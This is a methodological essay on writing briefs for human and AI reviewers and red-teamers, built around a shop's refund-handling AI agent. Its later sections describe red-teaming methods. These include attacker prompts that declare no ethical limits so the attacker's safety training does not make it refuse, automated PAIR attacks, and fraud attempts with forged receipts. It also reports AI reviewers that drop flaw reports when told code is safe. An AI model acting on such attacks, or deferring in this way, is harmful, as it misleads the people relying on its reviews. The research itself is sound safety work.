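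Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 called it helpful, though ten said they could find the flaws without it. Some went back to the code after reading an item and noticed what they had overlooked. A few read the list only after finishing their review, or ignored it. Others read the relevant item and still missed the MD5 flaw because they didn't know MD5 was weak. A plain statement that MD5 is unsafe for passwords might have helped them more than a question about it, although the experiment didn't test this.

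Braz and colleagues summarise earlier studies of checklists, which had mixed results. Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist reported more real issues and half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan, also studying students, found no significant difference. Lanubile and Visaggio, and Porter and colleagues, also found no significant difference when reviewers inspected requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Most of this work concerns an older, more formal kind of inspection, and much of it used students, so it's a weak guide to what a professional would do with a checklist today.

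A list can also help a team if each reviewer takes responsibility for a different part of it. Porter, Votta and Basili tested this on requirements documents in 1995. They gave each member of a team a particular class of defect to look for and a procedure for finding it. These teams found more defects than teams that used a general checklist or no set method. Some attempts to repeat the study found the same advantage, while others found none.

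Assigning each reviewer a class of defects is still reasonable for a team, because four reviewers with the same 60-item list may all tire at item 40. It is riskier for a single reviewer, because nobody else would catch the defects outside the assigned class.

### When one target hides another

Research on radiologists better illustrates what reviewers can miss when given a narrow instruction. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that each person read five scans with an average of ten nodules apiece. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked straight at it.

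*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether radiologists notice abnormalities they should report, which is a better measure of their work than whether they notice a gorilla inserted into a lung scan. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the mass and fifteen missed the lymph nodes. Experience did not predict who missed them, so a commissioner probably can't solve the problem by hiring more senior people.

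Unexpected findings like these are common. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* cites a review estimating that 24 percent of a mixed collection of radiology cases contained at least one finding unrelated to the main search. Radiologists have a duty to report such findings. If most of them can overlook a large tumour despite this duty, ending the brief with "and please report anything else you notice" may not achieve much.

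Williams and colleagues also ran a follow-up in which 30 radiologists looked for a broader range of abnormalities. Only 3 percent missed the breast mass and 10 percent missed the swollen lymph nodes, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) explains that these radiologists had a list of possible findings that included both. Here a list did help, perhaps because it gave people a target they weren't already looking for, whereas the reviewers with checklists in the code experiment were already looking for security flaws.

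Hults and colleagues describe another comparison in which naming a target helped. In brain scans of 60 patients with known lesions, radiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 patients, raising detection from 65 to about 93 percent. Since every patient had lesions, the comparison can't show how often the two would have reported a lesion in a healthy brain.

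Directing attention doesn't always have such a strong effect. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were either liver donors or kidney donors. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but detected no more abnormalities there than in the other organ. They may have expected to find problems in both organs, since looking for incidental findings is part of their job.

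Few studies measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of guidance in the same people. In one that did, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model head. Those whose display outlined the main anatomical structures steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed at least one of two unexpected problems (a loose screw and a misplaced optic nerve), compared with 12 of 17 who used an ordinary display. A visual overlay isn't a written instruction, and a later study with a different task found that overlays made no clear difference. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a brief only by how well people do the task it names.

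Extra tasks can have a similar effect. In the later overlay study, some surgeons counted the movements of two instruments while watching a video of an operation, and others only watched. Three of the 39 who counted noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. Both groups nearly always noticed a stray suture in the centre. A brief that makes reviewers log times or count messages while they read may therefore make them notice less, particularly in parts of the material that seem unimportant.

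Hults and colleagues argue that many of these studies don't isolate inattentional blindness, the failure to see something unexpected but fully visible while attending to another task. For instance, if a study contains two surprises, someone who notices the first may start looking for more. A missed tumour harms the patient whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. People can reserve some attention for something else if they know it may appear, but they can't deliberately watch for something they haven't imagined. For truly unexpected findings, Hults and colleagues suggest a second review by people with different expectations or goals.

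Radiologists may also stop searching after they find one abnormality. The shop's reviewers could similarly spot an obviously wrong refund in a chat and stop before the message where the agent reveals another customer's address. A brief can at least tell them to read each chat to the end.

### Many targets or a few

A brief can tell people how long to persist as well as what to look for. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of looking for software flaws. In depth-first work, the team chooses a few programs and studies them persistently. In breadth-first work, less experienced people do the minimum needed to start automated testing on many programs, then pass the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues.

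In the experiment, two teams of six people from US Cyber Command worked on OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. For four working days, Team A worked depth-first on two programs that accept network connections by default, while Team B worked breadth-first and could choose from about 1,000 other OpenWrt packages. Team B's leader encouraged its members to give up quickly and choose programs they could deal with in two hours. The teams then swapped methods for another four days.

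Both teams relied on fuzzing and mainly produced harnesses, pieces of code that feed a fuzzer's random input to one part of a program. The researchers ran each harness three times, for 24 hours each time, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and method | Harnesses written | Average bugs per run |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first (first period) | 8 | 2.7 |
| Team A, breadth-first (second period) | 42 | 31.3 |
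| Team B, breadth-first (first period) | 61 | 43.7 |
| Team B, depth-first (second period) | 12 | 4.0 |

Breadth-first work produced about eleven times as many bugs as depth-first work. Teams working breadth-first wrote about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found roughly twice as many bugs. They also found flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which are often serious, while depth-first work uncovered none. Participants found breadth-first work less frustrating, and all of them said it was easier for novices to contribute to.

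The comparison was unequal, because a thousand packages contain more bugs than two and the two depth-first programs were harder than the average package. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it illustrates their point, because a team that commits to one difficult program ignores easier bugs elsewhere. This is a fair defence for a team that may attack anything on a router, but it doesn't help a bank that needs to know whether one particular login system is safe. The two team leaders were also investigators in the study. There were only twelve participants, and the result was statistically significant only when the researchers combined both teams' results.

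The two methods differ in scope, so the experiment doesn't show that telling people to "give up quickly" would help if they had the same material to examine. The furniture shop has one agent with three tools, so it can't copy the method directly. It could ask its testers to try each tool briefly before any of them spends three days on refunds. This takes little time and gives them some evidence about where longer testing is likely to find problems.

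### The order of the material

Reviewers usually start at the top of what they receive. Most code review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 batches of proposed changes from 138 software projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of each change and whether the file contained only tests.

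Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed defects, so the study also included an experiment. In it, 106 people reviewed five short files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files in swapped positions.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out one level of membership | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
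| A missing command that led to a wrong shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report it as 64 percent lower odds of detection when the file came last, which corresponds to a 41 percent lower detection rate. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three-quarters of them thought a defect's position had not affected whether they found it, so asking reviewers whether they gave everything equal attention is evidently a poor way to check that they did.

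*Does Order Matter* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, September 2026) looked for the same effect in the later history of real projects. It examined 756,814 appearances of files in batches of changes, and classed a file as having a hidden bug if the next batch that changed it fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7 percent of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5 percent in thirtieth position.

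This is weak evidence that order matters. The correlation between position and hidden bugs was only 0.022, and the bug fix might concern an error introduced after the earlier review. Only batches of at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also mixes the effect of position with that of large batches. Each additional file in a batch lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7 percent, which is a more useful result for someone planning a review.

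Rahman and colleagues also cite the 2022 experiment as showing that reviewers were 64 percent more likely to detect bugs in the first file. The 64 percent was a reduction in odds, and it applied to only one of the two defects. As with the eightfold claim about security instructions, anyone who uses such research to justify a brief should look for the original counts.

Organizers can easily reduce the effect of reading order on the overall results by giving each reviewer the same material in a different random order. Each reviewer will probably still read the last items less carefully, but those won't be the same items for everyone. When files or messages make sense only in sequence, organizers can shuffle whole chats but should keep the messages within each chat in order.

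### One brief in two drafts

A brief seems to help most when it gives reviewers a goal they would not otherwise have in mind. The developers needed to be reminded about security, and the radiologists that a chest scan shows more than lungs. Once reviewers have the right goal, a detailed list may or may not help further. Reviewers given a single goal can also overlook others, so they may need to reread the material with a different one. No experiment has tested all of this together, and the evidence comes from developers and radiologists rather than people who review customer chats.

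Suppose the shop hires two outside reviewers for three days to read its 200 stored chats. Its first draft of the brief might look like this:

> Please review the attached 200 chats, which are in date order, and tell us about any problems with the agent. Answer every question on our 60-point quality checklist for every chat. Please also record the number of messages in each chat and how long the agent took to reply. You have three days.

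Reviewers can't tell from the word "problems" whether the shop cares about fraud, spelling or slow replies, and the checklist will push them towards whatever it mentions most. Sixty questions about 200 chats require 12,000 answers. In three working days of seven and a half hours, each reviewer would have less than seven seconds per answer, including the time to read the chat, and would probably fill in the form with very little thought. A computer could count the messages and measure the reply times.

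A second draft could use the same three days differently:

> Our agent can refund up to £100 without asking anyone. We want to know whether dishonest customers can get money or other people's details out of it. Report any payment or disclosure that a trained clerk would have refused. A clerk pays a refund only if the order belongs to the customer's account and the parcel is lost or back in our warehouse. We print order numbers on the outside of our parcels, so knowing one doesn't prove that the order is the customer's. Read all 200 chats in the order on your own sheet, for no more than three minutes each. If something looks wrong, note the chat's number and a few words, then move on. Afterwards, return to the chats you noted and read each to the end, even if you have already found a flaw in it. On the third day, stop looking for fraud. Reread the 60 chats on your second sheet for advice that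 could injure someone, for customers who got worse help than others, and for anything else that we would want to put right.

The evidence for these changes varies in strength.

| Change in the second draft | Reason | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It names fraud and disclosure as the goal | Reviewers may not think of either if the brief asks only for "problems" | Strong for developers reading code, untested for chats |
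| It states facts about refunds instead of asking 60 questions | A question doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to answer it | Weak, because it rests on reviewers' explanations of their own mistakes |
| It gives each reviewer a different order | Both reviewers would otherwise be least attentive to the same chats | Moderate, since order clearly affected detection of only one of two defects |
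| It sets a time limit for the first reading | One puzzling chat could otherwise take up a morning | Weak, because the breadth-first teams also had different material |
| It drops the message counts | Counting may leave less attention for unexpected flaws | Moderate, from one experiment with surgeons |
| It asks for a second reading with different goals | Someone looking for fraud may not notice dangerous advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall | Strong that people miss such things, but untested as a remedy |

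The second draft still has drawbacks. The first reading may take ten hours, and each reviewer rereads only 60 chats on the third day, so both could miss dangerous advice in the rest. The shop can reduce that risk by giving the reviewers different sets of 60, but then only one person would check each chat for such advice. The shop also has to decide whether to mention the forged receipt from March, which both drafts leave out.

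## Writing instructions for red-teaming AI models

Red-teamers start the conversations they examine, unlike reviewers of stored chats, so their brief affects which flaws can appear as well as which ones they notice. Evidence on how to write such a brief comes from records of past exercises and from a large simulation in which AI models did the testing.

Anthropic researchers used an often-cited open brief in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). They asked 324 US crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. They suggested a few topics and told participants to be creative and avoid obvious profanity, but did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective. After each message, participants saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one, which doubled their chances of catching a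 bad answer.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, but about 50 workers made roughly 80 percent of them. With a brief this open, the results depend heavily on the habits of the most active testers. Ganguli and colleagues also encouraged people to choose topics they could tolerate. That protects testers, but the exercise will miss any topic that most of them would rather avoid.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a much narrower task. Testers learned that a chatbot called Sparrow sometimes broke a particular rule, such as one against making assumptions about the user. They had to pick a topic on which Sparrow might break the rule, hold a reasonable conversation, and try to steer it into doing so. Anyone who commissions testing this way can count the attempts to break each rule and see which rules nobody has tested. But the method finds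 few problems that the rules don't cover.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) generated a new brief for each conversation. A program filled in a template with random values for the rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group. Testers chose the topic before they started. In one brief, the tester's task was to get the model to break a rule about dangerous goods and activities, trying anything they could think of while posing as someone who wanted to understand a subject.

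In this way, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations, each taking about twelve minutes. Because the program combined the settings at random, the researchers could later work out which ones led to failures. No single race or gender stood out, but the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of women of colour than about white men. An open brief would probably not have produced enough comparable conversations to reveal this.

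The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the furniture shop varies the kind of loss (four values), the tool (three), the kind of customer (three) and the amount of pressure (three). That makes 108 combinations. Its four testers could hold about 1,200 fifteen-minute conversations in ten days, or about eleven for each combination. An attack that works 5 percent of the time would have a 57 percent chance of failing in all eleven. The shop would still have 400 conversations about each tool, enough to compare the tools roughly.

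Testers can also take in only so many instructions, so Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five settings. They warn that specialists may find it hard to use their expertise under such a detailed brief, and suggest giving them the settings as starting points instead.

### Did the detailed briefs widen the search?

Weidinger and colleagues compared their own conversations to Anthropic's, to those from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, where people attacked eight models, and to conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad model behavior. They sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to group them by similarity into twenty clusters. The last column below adds up the paper's counts for each source's three largest clusters.

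| Source | Three largest themes | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias, racism, medical topics | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts, explicit or creative writing, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training, personal and financial data, passwords | 43% |
| Users' complaints | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% |

By this measure, the STAR conversations were about as concentrated as Anthropic's and more concentrated than DEF CON's. The abstract of *STAR* claims improved coverage, but these counts support only the paper's conclusion that open briefs did not give broader coverage than structured ones. The structured briefs did direct testers to the areas the researchers wanted tested. The comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and testers and took place in different years. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge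 that they compared existing datasets instead of running an experiment.

All three exercises nearly missed the most common subject of users' complaints, requests for advice and recommendations. These made up 30 percent of the flagged conversations but at most 1.3 percent of any red team's. Users may flag an answer just because it is useless, so this doesn't prove that the testers missed serious harm. But it suggests that the shop could improve its brief with little effort by reading a few hundred customer complaints before deciding which settings to vary.

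*STAR* also shows why a brief needs to define a flaw carefully. Its raters disagreed about whether a story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule, and whether a disclaimer excused it. On hate speech, raters from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50 percent of cases, and other raters in 41 percent. But attackers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than others. A commissioner with few testers from an affected group might therefore do better to have them judge answers than write attacks.

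### Thirteen ways in which briefs differ

More recent briefs vary even more. Feffer and colleagues describe a 73-word brief in which the Korean university KAIST asks for stereotypes about provincial universities and offers hint cards to anyone who gets stuck. In another brief, the AI security company Gray Swan asks professionals to work as they would for a paying client and to look for severe flaws first. The UK AI Security Institute's brief for a public competition is 373 words long and includes categories of bad behaviour and detailed rules.

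Briefs for AI attackers usually assign a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and often say that the attacker has no ethical or legal limits, because its safety training might otherwise make it refuse. Briefs for people more often list forbidden actions. An AI attacker may also receive a score after every attempt and use it to improve the next one, while a judge usually assesses people's attacks afterwards. A commissioner who uses both kinds of tester will probably need a separate brief for each.

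Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and sorted these differences into thirteen dimensions. The last column shows how they treated each dimension in the simulation that followed.

| Dimension | Range in real exercises | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one named risk | Varied on purpose |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured afterwards |
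| Examples | None to complete worked attacks | Taken from the original brief |
| Definitions of harm | None to detailed categories with criteria | Taken from the original brief |
| Testers' expertise | None required to licensed professionals | Constant |
| Target and access | A chat window to direct access to an AI agent | Five targets, same access |
| Rules of conduct | Forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethical limits | Came with the original brief |
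| Tester's role | Attacking only, or judging and reporting too | Constant |
| Evaluation | A verdict afterwards, or a score during the attack | Constant |
| Format | Free-form reports to fixed templates | Constant |
| Time and attempts | Thirty minutes to two weeks, or a limit on queries | Constant |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester separately | Constant |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safer | Not applicable |

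The list is a good checklist for anyone drafting a brief, though others might divide the material differently. Three of the researchers read overlapping parts of the material and discussed their disagreements, but they did not measure how often they agreed. They also had to rely on public reports, some of which mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

### Forty-five briefs for an AI attacker

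Feffer and colleagues started the simulation with five real briefs written for people: the KAIST, Gray Swan and UK briefs described above, Anthropic's open brief, and one from Meta that defines three kinds of offensive language. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each to ask for one of three harms (to autonomy, to the body or to the mind) at one of three levels of detail. Low-detail briefs named the broad harm, medium-detail briefs named a narrower harm within it, and high-detail briefs added a specific example. For autonomy, the three levels were loss of control over one's decisions or work, misuse of intellectual property, and copying a long passage from a particular novel.

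This produced 45 briefs. The same model then acted as the attacker and wrote 100 opening attacks from each brief. Sending these straight to the targets did not work, so the researchers used PAIR, an automated method that revises an attack in response to the target's answers. They ran every set against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 6 or more. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 for analysis.

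| Property of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Feffer and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts whether each attack succeeds. For each of the four properties, it estimates how the odds of success change when the other three stay the same. It also gives each target, harm and original brief its own baseline, so that an unusually weak target, for instance, doesn't make a brief look effective. To test each property, the researchers removed it from the model and checked whether the fit got significantly worse. It did for all four, most clearly for length and least clearly for definitions (p = 0.042).

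Long briefs had the highest raw success rate, but short briefs did better than long ones once the statistical model adjusted for the other factors. One likely reason is that long briefs more often included examples, which were themselves linked to higher success.

The researchers suggest that a short brief leaves the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, while a long one gives it material for a convincing cover story. A medium brief may restrict the attacker without helping it much. Examples may help because the attacker can imitate them, and definitions may hurt because formal descriptions of harm trigger refusals. These explanations are reasonable, but the simulation did not test them.

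### How far the results hold

The dip and recovery across levels of detail does not appear in all three harms.

| Harm | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Feffer and colleagues point out that the recovery comes entirely from psychological harm. Results also differed by target. On GLM-5.2, which has strong safeguards, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9 percent at low detail to 5.3 percent at high detail, while on Mistral-Small it rose from 11.5 to 15.7 percent. So a commissioner can't use the simulation to decide how specific a brief should be in general, because that depends on what the brief asks for and how strong the target's safeguards against it are.

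Changing the brief's level of detail also changed what testers were asked to find. Copying a novel and taking decisions out of a user's hands are different failures, even if a taxonomy puts both under autonomy. If one is easier to produce, the success rate will change regardless of how well the brief is worded. The two briefs differ in scope rather than framing, so even a perfectly thorough tester would treat them as different jobs.

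The results for length, examples and definitions have a different weakness, because the researchers did not assign these properties at random. Only the Anthropic and UK briefs had examples, and only the Meta and UK briefs had definitions. The 20,812 attacks were based on only five original briefs, which differ in many other ways. Gray Swan's brief is meant for people attacking a computer network. After one rewrite of it, the attacker's opening messages included a request to check whether a roof hatch would open without a key, which a chatbot can't do. Gray Swan's brief has no examples, but it may have lowered the success rate of the group without examples for unrelated reasons.

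The effect of a brief's length is also hard to isolate. The paper illustrates it with a short brief from KAIST, a medium one from Gray Swan and a long one from Anthropic, which differ in purpose and style as well as length. For physical harm, success rose with length.

The finding about definitions is weaker still. The researchers classified each rewritten brief by whether the original had a definition, but they always gave the rewriting model a definition of the harm, and it sometimes copied this into the new brief. One rewritten version of Anthropic's brief includes a full definition of intellectual-property harm, yet the researchers counted it as having none. This result is therefore not a good reason for a commissioner to drop definitions from a brief.

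The four properties together explain about 6 percent of the variation in success, or about 10 percent with the target, harm and original brief included. Chance has a large influence on whether any single attack works, so even properties that matter may explain little of the variation. Attacks from briefs with examples succeeded about one and a half times as often as the others, a difference that would matter to most commissioners if the examples caused it.

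A higher success rate is not necessarily what they want, though. The simulation did not count distinct flaws, so the attacker could have raised its score by repeating a trick from an example. The rate also doesn't reflect severity. In one answer that counted as harmful, the target filled in an energy drink branding form with Red Bull's name and a description of its logo.

The main limitation of the findings is that no people took part as testers. The attacker was a fairly small model that refused the work unless the researchers switched off its reasoning. A person won't refuse because a definition sounds dangerous, and can ask what an unclear sentence means. For example, the rewritten KAIST briefs refer to a hint card that they don't contain, and a human tester would have asked for it.

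Feffer and colleagues concede much of this. They call the evidence on length, examples and definitions observational and say that other differences between the original briefs may explain it. They present the simulation as a proof of concept that cannot replace research with people. They rewrote real briefs, aiming for versions that a practitioner might plausibly use. They also give examples of different briefs leading to different attacks, as evidence that the briefs changed more than the judge's scores. For the same harm, one attack cast the target as a forum moderator and another cast it as a therapist.

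These replies support the claim that an AI attacker's brief affects what it tries, but not specific advice to write short briefs or leave out definitions.

### A stronger model as target and attacker

Feffer and colleagues repeated parts of the simulation with an unnamed frontier model (one of the most capable available). They report that the main findings held, but the details in their appendix are less clear.

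The researchers first added the frontier model as a sixth target and pooled its results with those from the original five. All four properties (length, definitions, detail and examples) stayed significant, but the original five targets supplied most of the data. When the researchers analysed the 4,153 attacks on the frontier model alone, definitions remained significant, and detail and examples were barely significant. Length, the strongest predictor in the main analysis, was not significant (p = 0.328).

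The new target also undermines the paper's broader claim that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target. Among the original five targets, a typical change of target multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Adding the much better defended frontier model raises the figure for targets to about 5.7. The two original figures were close because the five targets were about equally easy to attack.

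The researchers then had a frontier model rewrite the briefs and write the attacks, and analysed 15,807 attempts. Success rates rose overall. Detail and length were still significant, but examples (p = 0.083) and definitions (p = 0.182) were not. When the researchers removed the part of the statistical model that gives each original brief its own baseline, all four were highly significant.

The researchers removed the model's term for the original brief because examples and definitions never vary within a brief, so the model can't easily separate their effect from that of everything else about the brief. Removing the term doesn't solve this problem, because the analysis then treats thousands of attacks as separate evidence about examples, when only five texts differ in whether they have any. A better test would use twenty or more briefs, each written with and without examples but otherwise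 unchanged.

### Briefs built from known weaknesses

The examples in a brief can shape what testers find. Anthropic's brief suggested only four topics, one of which was asking for help with something illegal. In the sample Weidinger and colleagues analysed, 36 percent of the Anthropic conversations fell into the two clusters about crime and malicious acts. They treat this as a sign that testers with open briefs drift towards familiar flaws, and say Anthropic had not made malicious use a key target. But the suggestion may have primed the testers. Crime is also an obvious thing to try, so separating the two explanations would have required a second group whose brief left out that example.

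The danger grows when a commissioner bases each brief on the last report. Suppose the shop's agent is equally weak against forged documents and requests for other people's addresses, and testers find one flaw of either kind for every ten hours they spend on it. The brief mentions the forged receipt from March, so the team spends 240 hours on documents and 60 on addresses, and reports 24 document flaws and 6 address flaws. If the shop concludes that documents are four times as big a problem and devotes all of next year's test to them, it will find no address flaws and may think it has fixed them.

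Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewarding testers for easily identified harms pushes them further towards familiar attacks. They paid their own testers for their time so that nobody had a reason to rush. The shop instead pays a flat £500 per flaw, which gives testers a reason to rush, and a variation on the March receipt is probably the quickest way to earn it.

Some automated attackers learn from collections of past attacks, so they too can repeat old findings, though they aren't necessarily limited to them. Ganguli and colleagues describe an earlier automated method that built on about 5,000 conversations in which people had tried to get chatbots to say offensive things. It found several kinds of harm, including leaks of private training data. Still, if an attacker starts only from examples of forged receipts, its failure to find problems with addresses wouldn't be good evidence that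 the shop has none.

A commissioner sometimes wants to test a known weakness, for example to check whether an earlier attack still works after a repair. An open brief would waste most of the testers' time for this purpose. A targeted brief like Sparrow's is suitable, with the earlier attack included in full.

The testers should start by repeating the attack on the old version, to confirm that it works in the test set-up and to measure how often. If it succeeded in 30 percent of attempts before the repair, five failures in a row would happen 17 percent of the time even if the repair had done nothing, and ten in a row about 3 percent of the time. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 3 percent, which a patient fraudster might find worthwhile.

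They should then vary the attack, because the fix may only work against the original receipt. They could forge an invoice or a courier's email, write in another language, or spread the request over several messages. Building these briefs from settings, as *STAR* did, works well here because the goal stays the same while the document, language and pressure change.

Some of the testers should also pose as honest customers with genuine receipts. An agent that refuses every refund would pass all the fraud tests, and the shop would discover the problem only when customers complained.

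The shop should record the results of a repair check separately from the results of the open search. Otherwise, hundreds of failed attempts at a flaw it has already fixed would lower the overall attack success rate and make the agent look safer against attacks nobody has tried.

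## Deciding what reviewers are told about earlier findings

The shop could tell reviewers about more than the forged receipt from March. Last year's testers reported that the address tool was sound, and a clerk has written comments beside some of the 200 stored chats. A reviewer who reads all this may save time, or may look only where somebody has already looked. The evidence so far suggests that telling human reviewers about one real flaw does little harm to their work. But telling AI reviewers that the system is sound can make them report much less.

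### A colleague's comment

Code reviewers usually see each other's comments as soon as somebody writes them. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether seeing earlier comments narrows what reviewers find. Each of 85 developers, most with at least three years' professional experience, reviewed one of two short pieces of Java code, each with three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected this group to find the second matching bug more often and to overlook the bug of a different type.

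In the first piece, the comment was about a crash when another part of the program passes in an empty value. Developers rarely check for empty values because they assume the other part already has. In the second piece, the comment was about a more familiar bug, a wrong result in an unusual case.

| Bug still to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| First piece, same type as the comment (rarely checked) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
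| First piece, other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second piece, same type as the comment (familiar) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second piece, other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues say the comment made people 12 times more likely to find the bug, but 12 is the odds ratio, and the detection rate rose about fivefold. They conclude that the comment reminded people of something they would not otherwise have checked, much as a request to look for security flaws did in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

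The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker. In both pieces, people who saw a comment found the other type of bug slightly less often. Across the two pieces, 27 of 43 people (63 percent) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71 percent) found it without one. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 28 points worse with a comment to 11 points better. Spadini and colleagues argue that the effect would be trivial even if ten times as many people had produced the same proportions. That is hard to accept for the first piece, where 33 percent of people missed the other bug with the comment and 18 percent missed it without the comment.

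The developers were not unusually hard to influence. In a separate test, the researchers flashed words containing the letter T on a screen, too fast for the developers to notice what the words had in common, then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70 percent leaned towards T. Everyone who found the rarely checked bug after seeing the comment said the comment had influenced them at least somewhat.

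However, the task may have been too small for a comment to do much harm. Someone looking for three bugs in a short piece of code can follow up the comment and still read the rest. The shop's reviewers have 200 chats and three days, so time spent on forged receipts leaves less for other problems. The comments in the experiment were also all correct, and none of them said that the code was fine.

The usual argument for hiding comments comes from scientific peer review, where referees normally write their first opinions separately so that they don't copy each other's mistakes. Spadini and colleagues point out that hiding comments in a software team would make people report the same bug twice and learn less from their colleagues, and they found no bias strong enough to justify these drawbacks. The drawbacks are smaller for the shop, because its reviewers are outsiders who will leave after three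 days and it can delete a duplicate report in seconds.

### Telling an AI reviewer that the code is sound

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, gave six language models 247 open-source files with a known security flaw and 250 in which developers had repaired one. Each model judged every file under five prompt wordings. One was neutral, one said the code might contain a flaw, one said it did, one said it was probably free of flaws, and one said it certainly was. The two wordings that expressed certainty also named the type of flaw.

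Telling the models that a flaw was present made little difference to five of the six, because they already reported nearly every file. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, found fewer flaws after a weak hint (44 percent instead of 68) and more after a definite statement (83 percent). Telling the models definitely that the named type of flaw was absent lowered detection in all six, by 7 to 94 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which had the smallest drop.

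GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop. It reported 97.2 percent of the flawed files after the neutral request, but only 3.6 percent after the claim that they were free of the flaw. This looks as if one sentence had ruined an excellent reviewer. But after the neutral request GPT-4o-mini also reported 96.8 percent of the repaired files, and after the claim it reported 2.0 percent of them. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate gives:

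neutral request: 0.972 − 0.968 = 0.004

told that the code is free of bugs: 0.036 − 0.020 = 0.016

A perfect reviewer would score 1 on this measure, and a reviewer who picked files at random would score about 0, however many files it picked. The shop's reviewer with a 75 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate scores 0.65. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 0 with either wording. With the neutral request it reported about 482 of the 497 files, so anyone using its answers would still have had to check nearly all of them.

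The claim changed how readily GPT-4o-mini called something flawed (its willingness to report) but hardly changed how well its reports separated flawed items from sound ones (its ability to discriminate). A detection rate alone can't show which of the two changed. The table shows the same subtraction for all six models.

| Model | Neutral request | Told that the code is free of bugs |
|---|---|---|
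| GPT-4o-mini | 0.972 − 0.968 = 0.004 | 0.036 − 0.020 = 0.016 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.684 − 0.684 = 0.000 | 0.085 − 0.052 = 0.033 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.968 − 0.952 = 0.016 | 0.538 − 0.492 = 0.046 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.955 − 0.928 = 0.027 | 0.794 − 0.664 = 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.974 − 0.957 = 0.017 | 0.755 − 0.549 = 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.957 − 0.880 = 0.077 | 0.888 − 0.712 = 0.176 |

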